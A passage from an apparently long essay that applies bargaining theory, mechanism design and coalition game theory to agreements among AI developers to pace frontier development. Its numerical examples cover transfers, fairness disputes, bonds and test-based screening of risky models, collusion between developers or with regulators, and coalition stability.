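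The choice of rule can reduce this waste. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties that divide their resources between production and "guns", a term that also covers legal costs, and then share a disputed resource by a rule they both know in advance. It compares equal gains, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal sacrifice, under which each party falls equally far short of the most it could have hoped for. When the parties were alike, both did best under equal sacrifice and worst under equal gains. Under equal gains, a party that arms gets the whole benefit while both share the lost production. Under equal sacrifice, arming also reduces the best payoff the party could hope for, which lowers its share. No rule was best for both when the parties were very different or had little to fight over. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed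 Resource*, a later, similar study, finds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but that equal gains and equal sacrifice can each lead to none when the parties have a lot to gain from trade.

This remedy no longer works when payments are free. A could then get at most 132, B 112 and C 92, and subtracting an equal sacrifice of 42 from each gives 90, 70 and 50 again. A designer who wants to discourage preparation would have to tie the division to something the parties can no longer change, such as their positions on a date before the talks began. But a developer whose position has since improved may refuse to sign if the old figures give it less than it could get by racing.

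All these calculations assume that the developers know one another's disagreement payoffs. A developer that can keep its own payoff private may get the same advantage more easily by exaggerating it.

### What can serve as payment

Money is the simplest transfer because a unit of it is worth about the same to everyone. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Without money, the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has no better way to compensate Jack for what he receives. If they can also use money, and the values are measured in money, Bill keeps the ball and the total gain rises from 17 to 18. A payment from Bill to Jack then leaves each with a gain of 9.

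Computing power and model access can, like Bill's ball, be worth more to the giver than to the recipient. A developer may need its chips more than the recipient does, and a company may gain little from access to a rival's best model if it already has a similar one. Sharing either can also help the recipient race. Safety research is better to share because the giver loses little by doing so, and also benefits if the research lowers the recipient's risk of disaster.

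Developers could also transfer shares of the prize. The payoffs of 90, 70 and 50 are about 43, 33 and 24 percent of the 210 total. If the developers fix those shares in advance, none of them gains by racing alone, just as with guaranteed equal thirds. In Gan's model, each lab still ignores most of the hazard it causes when the contest for the prize is removed. Even so, removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent. Sharing the prize would therefore do more for safety than a cash payment of the same value, but it would also remove much of the reason to offer customers a better product.

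Who pays whom depends on what each party gives up. Suppose C closed its frontier programme and A and B split the market, with 105 each. To reach 90, 70 and 50 for A, B and C respectively, A would have to pay C 15 and B would have to pay C 35.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft about races between states, explain why buying off a laggard in this way may fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A court that could enforce the contract would solve both problems, but states have no such court, and companies might not have one either for a deal about the pace of AI.

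Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader should share technology instead. The laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research and receives the leader's discoveries in other areas. These discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear power if those others promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, although Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other causes contributed and that some people think civilian help spread weapons technology. When the reward for coming first is high, such a deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind cannot threaten the leader, and one that is close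 behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept the deal.

A laggard may also need to compensate the leader, as C does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty between two states in which the laggard offers concessions to a leader that is reluctant to join. Even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might join on equal terms if it thinks the risk of disaster is high enough and the prize is not too large.

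A regulator could contribute public money, computing power, government contracts or protection from lawsuits, and the effect depends on the conditions it attaches. If it gives A 12 whether or not there is an agreement, A's disagreement payoff rises to 81, the surplus stays at 63, and A ends up 12 richer. If it gives the 12 only when all three developers pace, the surplus grows to 75 and each developer gets 4 more. A regulator can also use penalties. If it reduces every developer's payoff from an open race by 10, the surplus grows from 63 to 93 and the division remains 90, 70 and 50, but each developer has more to lose from a breakdown.

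If no transfer is possible, the developers can only sign or refuse the equal split of 70 each. A gains 1 from signing. If A raised its disagreement payoff by 2, it would refuse, and the three would lose an agreement worth 61 to them. They might try to keep A by allowing it to go faster than the others, but that would increase the risk for everyone.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Talks can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone and the parties know it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that bargain over how closely to monitor each other. In the model, both may still race even when some level of monitoring would leave both better off. One possible reason for such failures is that the parties disagree about what division is fair.

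A might argue that developers should divide the 210 in proportion to what they would get in a race, which gives 98.6, 70 and 41.4. C might argue that all three are giving up the same thing and should get 70 each. Giving each developer the same gain over racing falls between these two divisions. All three divisions give every developer more than it would get from racing. But if A insists on 98.6 and C on 70, their demands and B's 70 add up to 238.6, which is more than the 210 available.

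The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence would not remove this problem. The article is mainly about AI systems that bargain for their developers, but it says many of its remedies should also help with races among developers. A party may refuse an offer that beats its disagreement payoff because accepting every such offer would invite others to exploit it. It therefore commits in advance to a standard of fairness, and if the other side has committed to a different one, bargaining skill doesn't help. The article cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. People who grow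 up in different places may therefore have different standards of fairness, though strangers may also bargain badly just because they distrust each other.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports such failures among simple learning programs. In one game, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option has the larger total, and the second is more equal. When paired, separately trained programs did slightly worse than programs trained together if both aimed at the same idea of fairness, and much worse if they aimed at different ones. In a more complex game, some programs also treated play based on a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it. Developers could easily make the same mistake about a rival that is following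 its own reading of an agreement.

When two programs could each switch between several ideas of fairness, they failed to coordinate only if they had none in common. But a flexible program that met a rigid one ended up following the rigid one's rule. A developer that is open to compromise therefore makes agreement more likely but may get less from it.

One reply is that the parties can settle on a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone. For equal developers, equal shares are an obvious focal point. Unequal developers may have several, since both 70 each and a gain of 21 each are round enough to stand out.

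A mediator could propose one of the three divisions. B would suit this role, since it gets 70 under all of them and loses 21 if the talks fail. A mediator could also toss a coin between A's proposal and C's, which would give A 84.3 and C 55.7 on average. Even the loser of the toss would do better than by racing. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests using existing forums such as the Partnership on AI or standards bodies. These can combine several issues in one negotiation, so a party that concedes on one can gain on another.

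The parties could also agree on a procedure for dividing the gains before they argue about the division itself. But each procedure will favour someone, so they may disagree about that too. The Center calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". It proposes agreeing early, before the parties know whom a procedure will favour. A developer that thinks it equally likely to end up in the position of A, B or C expects 70 under all three divisions, so it has no reason to fight over the choice, and it would lose 21 if the talks failed. Developers that already know who is ahead can't use this method to divide today's market, but they could still agree now on how to divide the gains from a limit that none of them has reached.

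## Getting truthful reports about risk

A developer may understate its accident risk to avoid delaying a release or alarming its investors, just as it may exaggerate what it could expect from a race. A regulator may exaggerate the risk if it wants caution regardless of how large the risk is, or keep quiet about what it has learned from intelligence sources to protect them. Each side knows the other has reasons to mislead it, so even an honest warning may have no effect.

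### A menu that separates safe models from risky ones

Suppose a developer has a new model ready. Releasing it now is worth 10 to the developer, and delaying until the danger has gone is worth 6. If released now, a safe model has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident and a risky one has a 20 percent chance. Only the developer knows which kind it has, and the public bears the harm. If the regulator relies on developers to report which kind they have, and lets safe models out now, every developer will say its model is safe.

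The regulator can instead let the developer choose between delaying and releasing now with a bond, which it loses if there is an accident. With a bond of *b* and an accident risk of *p*, releasing is worth 10 − *pb*. A developer with a safe model prefers to release if 10 − 0.02*b* is more than 6, which requires a bond below 200. A developer with a risky model prefers to delay if 10 − 0.2*b* is less than 6, which requires a bond above 20.

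| Bond | Value of releasing a safe model | Value of releasing a risky model | Result, if delay is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Both release |
| 15 | 9.7 | 7 | Both release |
| 100 | 8 | −10 | Only the safe model comes out |
| 250 | 5 | −40 | Both delay |

With any bond between 20 and 200, a developer will release a safe model but not a risky one, so the regulator can infer from its choice which kind it has. A natural choice is a bond equal to the harm that an accident would do to the public. If that harm is 100, releasing a safe model is worth 8 to everyone combined and releasing a risky one is worth −10, and a bond of 100 gives the developer the same payoffs.

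The menu is incentive compatible because each kind of developer does best by choosing the option meant for it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he required honesty to be a party's best choice whatever the others report. Later work often requires only that honesty be best on average for a party that expects the others to be honest.

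If parties can reach an outcome in equilibrium under any scheme, including an auction or several rounds of questions, they can also reach it under one that asks for their types and makes honesty the best answer. This result, the revelation principle, means a designer can rule out an outcome by showing that no honest scheme produces it, without trying every other scheme. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves the principle by imagining a mediator who sends each party's messages for it. If a risky developer would have sent a certain misleading message under the original scheme, the mediator asks for its type and, on hearing "risky", sends that message. The developer can't gain by telling the mediator "safe", because the mediator would then send a safe developer's message, which the risky developer could have sent under the original scheme and chose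 not to.

An agreement that parties are free to refuse must also satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that each party expects at least as much from joining as from staying out. A regulator that can withhold a licence doesn't need to meet this constraint. Suppose, though, that a developer outside the agreement can release without a bond and get 10. With a bond of 100, a safe developer then needs a payment of 2 to join, and a risky one needs 4 to delay. The risky developer still has no incentive to claim to be safe, because it would then expect 10 + 2 − 20 = −8. The payment of 2 only returns what a safe developer expects to lose on its bond, so the net cost of the scheme is the 4 that somebody has to pay for each delay.

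### When the developer cannot pay

A developer with only 15 in assets can lose no more than 15, even if it signs for a larger bond. Releasing a risky model is then worth 7 to it, so it will release. The regulator could instead make delay more attractive by paying developers to wait. A payment between 1 and 3.7 would again lead developers with risky models to wait and those with safe models to release, but the public would then be paying the owners of risky models.

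An accident may also leave nobody to collect the bond. If a court could collect after only one accident in ten, the bond would have to be ten times as large, between 200 and 2,000. If no courts and no company survived the accident, no bond would be large enough. Taking the money in advance would not help much either, because a developer that does not survive the disaster loses nothing more by forfeiting it.

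Both problems shrink if the payment depends on an event before any accident, such as a failed safety test. Suppose a risky model fails the test 60 percent of the time and a safe one fails 5 percent of the time. A developer that applies for immediate release and fails must delay release and pay a fee of 10. Applying is then worth 9.3 with a safe model and 1.6 with a risky one, so only the safe developer applies, and even a developer with 15 can afford the fee.

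This works only if the developer can't choose which results the regulator sees. If it can run the test three times in private and apply only when it has a pass to show, a risky model will produce at least one pass 78 percent of the time. The developer never pays the fee and expects about 9.1. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a party that publicly commits to one test and can then run others privately and show only some results. They find that if the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests were possible, and selective reporting would have been worthwhile, the party always does worse than if it could commit to showing every result. A developer with good results may therefore want a rule that makes it register tests in advance, or embedded evaluators who see every run.

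### Which safety rules can make unsafe providers opt out

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which safety requirements a regulator can enforce through incentives when it sees only how a model behaves. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that caps its income based on test results. The scheme works if every non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee, and so stays out, while every compliant provider can find a licence worth having. In one of their experiments, the fee was 15 and the highest possible income was 250. A licence could be based on any test that non-compliant providers pass at most 6 percent of the time, since 6 percent of 250 is 15.

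Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists exactly when the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. This means that the set includes its borderline cases and that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Many ordinary checklists aren't convex, so a mix of failing models can pass. Suppose a model must score more than 75 on both a cybersecurity test and a biosecurity test. One model scores 95 and 60, another scores 60 and 95, and both fail. But a provider that splits its customers' requests evenly between them scores 77.5 on both tests and passes, without improving either model. The regulator could fail every result that such mixing can produce, but it would then reject a single good model that scores 85 on both, because an even mix of two failing models, one scoring 95 and 75 and the other 75 and 95, gives the same result. A rule about the average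 of the two scores avoids the problem, but it lets in models that do very well on one test and badly on the other.

The theorem assumes that providers know how their models will perform and respond rationally to expected income. It also treats each provider separately, so it does not cover providers that agree on what to show the regulator.

### What private information costs a bargain

Buying a delay from a rival is harder than regulating one, because the buyer has private information too. Myerson's example about the sale of an object also works for a delay. Suppose developer A wants developer B to postpone a release. Waiting costs B either 0 or 80 and is worth either 100 or 20 to A. Each knows its own figure and considers the other's two possible figures equally likely. A deal can benefit both unless the delay costs 80 and is worth only 20.

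A mediator might ask A for its value and B for its cost, then set the price halfway between them. If B's cost is 0 and it says so, it gets 10 from a low-value A and 50 from a high-value one, or 30 on average. If it claims 80, it loses the deal with the low-value A but gets 90 from the high-value one, or 45 on average. B will therefore exaggerate its cost, and A has the same reason to understate its value.

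To keep both parties honest, the mediator must sometimes refuse a deal that would help them both. Under the best plan that treats the two alike, the deal always goes ahead if B's cost is 0 and A's value is 100. If only one of these is true, the deal goes ahead five times in six, and the price is set so that the whole gain of 20 goes to B if its cost is 0, or to A if its value is 100. If B's cost is 0, it then expects 33.3 whether or not it lies. One in nine of the beneficial deals fails, and the expected joint gain falls from 35 to 33.3.

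Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such losses are unavoidable in a wide class of two-party deals. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each party privately knows its own valuation, which tells it nothing about the other's.
- Valuations can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and either party's may be the higher.
- Either party can refuse after learning its own valuation.
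- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

No scheme can then complete every deal that would benefit both parties. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible scheme completes a deal only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Half of all pairs could gain from a deal, but only 28 percent of all pairs make one. The completed deals include the most valuable ones, so the parties get about 84 percent of the possible gain. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on voluntary agreements, but a designer should expect some beneficial ones to fail even when the parties negotiate well.

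A designer can also relax the conditions by using an outside subsidy to encourage honest reports, as in a rule that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found in the early 1970s. Suppose three developers are considering a joint testing centre that costs 60 and is worth 30, 25 and 15 to them. They build it if their reported values add up to more than 60, and each pays 60 minus what the other two reported. If all three report honestly, they pay 20, 15 and 5. A developer's own report affects whether they build the centre but not what it pays if they do, so honesty is its best choice whatever the others report. But the payments total only 40, so someone else has to pay the remaining 20.

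Compelling parties to join can replace the subsidy. The Royal Swedish Academy describes a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that is efficient and balances its budget, but that some parties would refuse to join once they knew their own types. Voluntary schemes also get worse as groups grow. If a project needs everyone's consent, the chance that the group funds it can fall towards zero, even when everyone knows that they would all gain. The Academy cites English villages, which drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French ones, perhaps because the French villages required unanimity. An agreement to pace development that needs every developer's consent has the same problem, although it should be less severe with six developers.

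Private information also changes what counts as a fair division. *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson, 1977; journal version 1979) extended Nash's bargaining theory to parties with private information. The parties bargain over a rule that turns their reports into actions and payments, and only incentive compatible rules count as feasible. Myerson selected the feasible rule that maximizes a product of gains, with one term for each type a party might be, weighted by that type's probability.

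Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived a different solution from three axioms. The first is a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second makes tossing a coin for the right to dictate the terms a solution whenever that would be efficient. The third makes the result depend only on payoffs multiplied by their probabilities. Under this solution, parties bargain as if they had "virtual" payoffs. Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, explains that these payoffs exaggerate the difference between a party and the types that would like to imitate it.

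For example, suppose that safe and risky models are equally common, and that preventing false claims of safety has a weight of 0.1 in the solution. A safe developer's virtual payoff is then 1.2 times its real payoff, minus 0.2 times what a risky developer would get in its place. If a bond of 100 costs a safe developer 2 and would cost a risky one 20, its virtual effect for the safe developer is 1.2 × (−2) − 0.2 × (−20), a gain of 1.6. The safe developer would therefore bargain as if it liked posting bonds, because a bond sets it apart from risky developers. The actual weight depends on the problem.

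### When the regulator knows more than the developer

A regulator that has compared many models may know more about a model's risk than its developer does, and the terms it offers then reveal part of what it knows. To keep its information secret, the regulator has to offer the same terms whatever it knows, but what it knows affects which terms it prefers. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes this dilemma and proposes that the regulator offer terms that would suit it whatever it knows, and let its information affect the outcome only after the developer has accepted.

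In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (1990), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found that the party making an offer generally benefits from keeping its information secret if that information does not directly affect the other party's payoff. This applies to a regulator's private view of how much political trouble a delay would cause, but not to accident risk, which affects the developer too.

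Suppose a bond of 100 is in force, and a developer that can't judge its own model thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is risky. Releasing is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2 to the developer, slightly more than the 6 from delay. The regulator knows whether the model is risky but wants a delay either way, valuing the delay at 5 if the model is safe and 20 if it is risky. If the regulator warns that the model is risky, the developer has no reason to believe the warning, because the regulator would say the same about a safe model.

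But the regulator could also promise to pay 6 if tests during the delay show that the model was safe. A regulator that knew the model was safe would pay 6 for a delay worth 5 to it, so only a regulator that knew the model was risky would gain by making the promise. The developer is better off accepting even if it doesn't work this out, because it gets 6 instead of −10 if the model is risky and 12 instead of 8 if it is safe.

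Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, start from offers like this one, which the other party would accept whatever it believed. They find that in equilibrium the informed party does at least as well as under the best such offer, whatever it knows. It may do better, and there can be many equilibria, so the theory often can't predict a single offer. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, propose narrowing the choice by picking an equilibrium that the informed party prefers. The practical lesson for regulators is that their warnings are more convincing when they would lose something by being wrong.

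### Disclosure between rivals, and trusted mediators

A developer that could prove how safe its model is would not need to post a bond. When developers can prove their risk levels, they often disclose them without being required to. The safest developer discloses first, and the next safest follows so that others don't assume it is riskier than it is. This continues until only the riskiest developer is silent, and others can identify it by its silence.

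DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, explain why a party may withhold private information even when disclosing it could prevent a conflict. In their example, adapted from earlier work, two countries are close to war over territory. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by letting the other's inspectors see it. But the inspectors would also learn where the army is vulnerable, so the country refuses and they fight. A developer that opened its model to a rival's inspectors might similarly reveal the methods that keep it ahead.

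DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other devices. It reveals its owner's information only to parties with the right device, then carries out the agreed actions. If one party submits a different device, the others withhold their information from that party but still share it among themselves, and use it to choose the most effective punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the parties can reach any feasible outcome in which each expects at least as much as it could get while being punished. The outcome no longer has to be incentive compatible, because parties prove their types instead of reporting them, so they can reach even the fully efficient deals that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

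The result depends on disclosures nobody can fake and commitments nobody can revoke, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems cannot provide them. Two developers could partly meet these requirements by each opening its test records to an outside inspector on condition that the other does too.

Another possibility is a trusted mediator who, in Myerson's theory, hears each party in confidence and tells each only what it should do. Confidentiality matters because the parties would otherwise adjust their reports. In the example of the delay, if B had a cost of 0 and learned that A's value was 100, it could claim a cost of 80 and expect 66.7 instead of 50.

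The mediator could be software. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. A language model could also mediate inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that prevents even the computer's owner from seeing or changing what a program does. The model could read each developer's terms in ordinary language, announce only whether a deal exists, and delete the rest.

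Both methods protect secrets, but neither ensures that reports are true, so honest reporting must still get developers a better deal than lying. The mediator can also reveal a report by refusing a deal. For example, if A's value is 100 and the mediator refuses, A can infer that B reported a cost of 80.

### Developers that agree on what to report

So far we have assumed that each developer decides alone what to report. Suppose two developers used the same training method, and both know it has a flaw that makes their models risky. The regulator asks both about the flaw and fines each 20 if their reports conflict. If both admit to the flaw, both must delay and get 6 each. A developer that denied it while the other told the truth would get 10 − 20 = −10, so honesty is an equilibrium.

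Joint denial is also an equilibrium, and it is better for the developers. Both release and get 10, while a developer that switched to the truth would be fined despite its honesty and get 6 − 20 = −14. The two may not need to talk, since each can guess that the other would also prefer to deny the flaw. The Royal Swedish Academy makes the general point that incentive compatibility ensures that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

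The Clarke-Groves rule is similarly vulnerable to developers exaggerating together. If the developers that value the testing centre at 30 and 25 both add 10 to their reports, each pays 10 less, and the subsidy has to cover the difference. Neither would gain by exaggerating alone.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, modeled collusion between two regulated firms as a contract. The firms also have secrets from each other, so their side deal has to be incentive compatible and attractive to join. The regulator could exploit this and lose nothing to collusion if it could offer the firms different terms, but collusion did harm if it had to offer both the same terms. That may be a problem for AI rules, which normally have to treat companies alike.

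Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim found a broader solution in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006). In many settings, a designer can do as well against colluding parties as against parties acting separately by making the group as a whole bear the consequences of what it reports. In the example, the regulator could drop the fine and require a bond of 100 from each developer that releases. With the flaw, releasing is then worth −10 to each developer, and agreeing to lie doesn't change that. But this solution requires parties that can pay and don't mind risk, so it fails where the bond fails. Che and Kim also assume that the parties coordinate their reports but not their decisions about whether to join. Developers that can stay out together have another way to pressure the designer.

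### Captured regulators and informants

A developer can also collude with the regulator. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a firm, an agency that may find evidence about it, and a legislature that relies on the agency. The agency can hide evidence but can't invent it. In the bond example, suppose an official finds proof that a model is risky. Hiding the proof is worth 4 to the developer, which gains that much by releasing the model instead of delaying it. If the developer can repay the official only indirectly, perhaps with a later job, and half the value is lost that way, the official gets at most 2. The government can therefore prevent the deal by paying officials more than 2 for such evidence.

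Laffont and Tirole emphasize another remedy, which is to reduce what the industry gains from a cover-up. If the government paid the developer 3 for delaying, hiding the evidence would be worth only 1, and a reward of just over 0.5 would keep the official honest. Very large bonds are a problem for the same reason. After an accident, a developer with 100 at stake would pay almost that much for an official finding that its model was not the cause. If officials can invent evidence as well as hide it, a reward for bad news encourages them to exaggerate, so someone else should check their findings.

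A regulator can also try to turn colluding developers against each other. When their reports conflict, it could investigate, fine only the one that lied, and reward the one that told the truth, instead of fining both. Suppose an investigation confirms 90 percent of true warnings and mistakenly confirms 10 percent of false ones. In the example of the joint denial, a reward above about 4.4 makes it worthwhile for one developer to tell the truth while the other lies. The reward must be below 40, or a developer with a sound model would raise a false alarm. It should also be no larger than the fine of 20, since otherwise the two could take turns informing on each other and share the profit.

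Competition authorities use a milder version of this against cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. Under a policy the US Department of Justice revised in 1993, a company automatically escapes prosecution if it is the first to confess and does so before an investigation begins. According to the department, applications for leniency then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

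That increase alone doesn't show that the policy deters cartels, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) therefore tracked the number of cartels discovered over time. If leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should first jump and then fall below their old level, and they did. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent. These estimates depend on his model of how cartels form and collapse.

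Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had volunteers play firms that could fix prices. Leniency for firms that reported their cartel deterred more cartels than fines alone, but made the surviving ones more stable. When informants also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

Employees can inform on their own companies too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied large fraud cases at US companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If 20 employees know that a risk report is false and each has an independent 5 percent chance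 of speaking up, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

Rewards for informants may work less well for AI risk than for price fixing. Cartel members usually know that they are breaking the law, and their messages can prove it. Two developers that both report a low accident risk may believe it, and an informant would need evidence, such as unreported test results, that they knew the risk was higher.

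## Testing the agreement against groups that leave together

The division of 90, 70 and 50 gives developers A, B and C the same gain of 21 over an open race, so none of them would leave the agreement on its own. But two of them might leave together. If B and C could combine their frontier programmes and expect 130 between them, they would reject an agreement that gives them 120. Suppose for now that all the developers have the same information, so any group can work out what it would get by leaving.

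### Divisions that no group can improve on

A coalition's worth is the most its members can expect in total if they leave together and share the proceeds as they like. A division is in the core if every coalition gets at least its worth. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is what party *i* gets and *v*(*S*) is the worth of coalition *S*, the condition for every *S* is

sum of *x*<sub>*i*</sub> over the members of *S* ≥ *v*(*S*)

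and the payoffs of all the parties must add up to what the agreement produces, here 210. According to Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Gillies was the first to define the core explicitly, although earlier writers had used it.

Suppose A and B are worth 150 together, A and C 120, and B and C 130. Alone, A, B and C are worth 69, 49 and 29, their payoffs from an open race.

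| Coalition | Worth | Gets under 90/70/50 | Gets under 80/75/55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 150 | 160 | 155 |
| A and C | 120 | 140 | 135 |
| B and C | 130 | 120 | 130 |

Moving 10 from A to the other two puts the division in the core. A has no good reply, because B and C can get 130 without it and would reject any division that gives A more than 80. The same reasoning limits B to 90 and C to 60. Many other divisions are also in the core, such as 70/80/60, so the core rules out some demands but leaves room for bargaining.

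Rules that look fair can fail this test. The Shapley value pays each party the average amount it adds when the parties join one by one in random order. Here A, B and C would get 81.7, 76.7 and 51.7, but B and C would still gain 1.7 by leaving together. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the value lies at the centre of the core if the game is convex, meaning that a party never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it. This game isn't convex because B adds 101 to C alone but only 90 to A and C together, which makes pairing with C an unusually good alternative for B.

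Now suppose the pairs are worth 150, 140 and 140. Each developer belongs to two pairs, so under any division the three pairs' payoffs add up to twice 210, or 420. But the pairs are worth 430 in total, so at least one pair must get less than its worth, and the core is empty.

The general condition for avoiding this is called balancedness. Suppose each developer can split its time among several coalitions, and a coalition whose members all give it half their time produces half its worth. If every developer gives half its time to each of its two pairs, they produce 75 + 70 + 70 = 215, more than the 210 the full agreement produces. A game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than the full agreement. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s that, when parties can pay one another freely, the core contains at least one division exactly when the game is balanced.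 With three developers, the only other timetables to check are the three working alone, and each pair working beside the developer it left out. These produce at most 209 here, so only the half-time timetable produces more than the full agreement.

The test also shows how large a change would fix the agreement. If a regulator added 5 on condition that all three stayed, the division 75/75/65 would satisfy every pair. Penalties that lowered the pairs' combined worth by 10 would also work.

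If neither is available, the designer can look for the terms that give groups the least to gain by leaving. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) takes this approach to games where no outcome withstands every coalition. It minimizes the average gain of a deviating coalition and proves that such a solution always exists. In the example, 73.3/73.3/63.3 leaves each pair with 3.3 to gain, so any cost of leaving above that, such as an exit fee, would hold the agreement together. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a model of climate treaties, charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable agreement.

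### What the others do when a group leaves

In a race, a coalition's worth depends on what the other developers do after it leaves. In the first example, the three equal developers get 70 each if they all pace. Suppose A and B break away and share whatever they earn.

| What A and B do | Their total if C keeps pacing | Their total if C races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 140 | 75.6 |
| One races and the other paces | 151.2 | 96 |
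| Both race | 144 | 98 |

The pair gets a total of 140 by staying in the agreement. If they leave and C keeps pacing, their best plan is for only one of them to race. The racer gets 113.4 and its partner gets 37.8, and they can split the total of 151.2 evenly. If they leave and C races, they get at most 98. So they leave if they expect C to keep pacing and stay if they expect it to race.

Whether the core is empty therefore depends on the assumption about the third developer. If it keeps pacing, the pairs' worths add up to 453.6, which is above 420, so the core is empty. If it races, the pairs' worths add up to 294, and every division that gives each developer at least 49 is in the core.

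Such games have externalities between coalitions. Game theorists describe them with a partition function, which gives each coalition a worth for every way the remaining parties might group themselves. To give each coalition a single worth, the analyst must assume how the others will respond. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reviews the usual assumptions. Under the alpha and beta assumptions, the others try to hurt the coalition as much as they can. Under gamma, each of the others acts alone, and under delta, they form a single coalition.

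Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz set out the gamma assumption in 1983 in general work on coalition formation, and others later applied it to cross-border pollution. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, proved that their pollution model has a non-empty gamma-core, the set of divisions that no coalition would leave if it expected the others to split up. They proved this by constructing a scheme that meets the condition. It refunds each country the cost of cutting its emissions and charges each a share of the total cost in proportion to the damage that an extra unit of pollution would do to it.

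For example, suppose pacing costs A 30, B 20 and C 10 in lost business, and A would suffer half of any extra damage while B and C would each suffer a quarter. They split the total cost of 60 in the same proportions, so they contribute 30, 15 and 15. A breaks even on the payments, B receives 5 and C pays 5, and all three benefit from the lower risk. However, the proof covers countries that damage one another through pollution, not companies that also compete for a market, so a designer would have to recheck the result against every coalition.

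Critics of Chander and Tulkens doubt that the remaining members would stop cooperating. In the table above, the threat is credible because C gets 49 by racing and only 24 by pacing alone. But when only one developer leaves, the two that remain may prefer to keep cooperating. Suppose each racer adds 12 points to the chance of disaster instead of 10, and A leaves.

| Reaction of B and C | A gets | B and C get in total |
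|---|---|---|
| Both keep pacing | 110.9 | 73.9 |
| They stay together and choose their best joint reply | 68.4 | 91.2 |
| They split up and each races | 44.8 | 89.6 |

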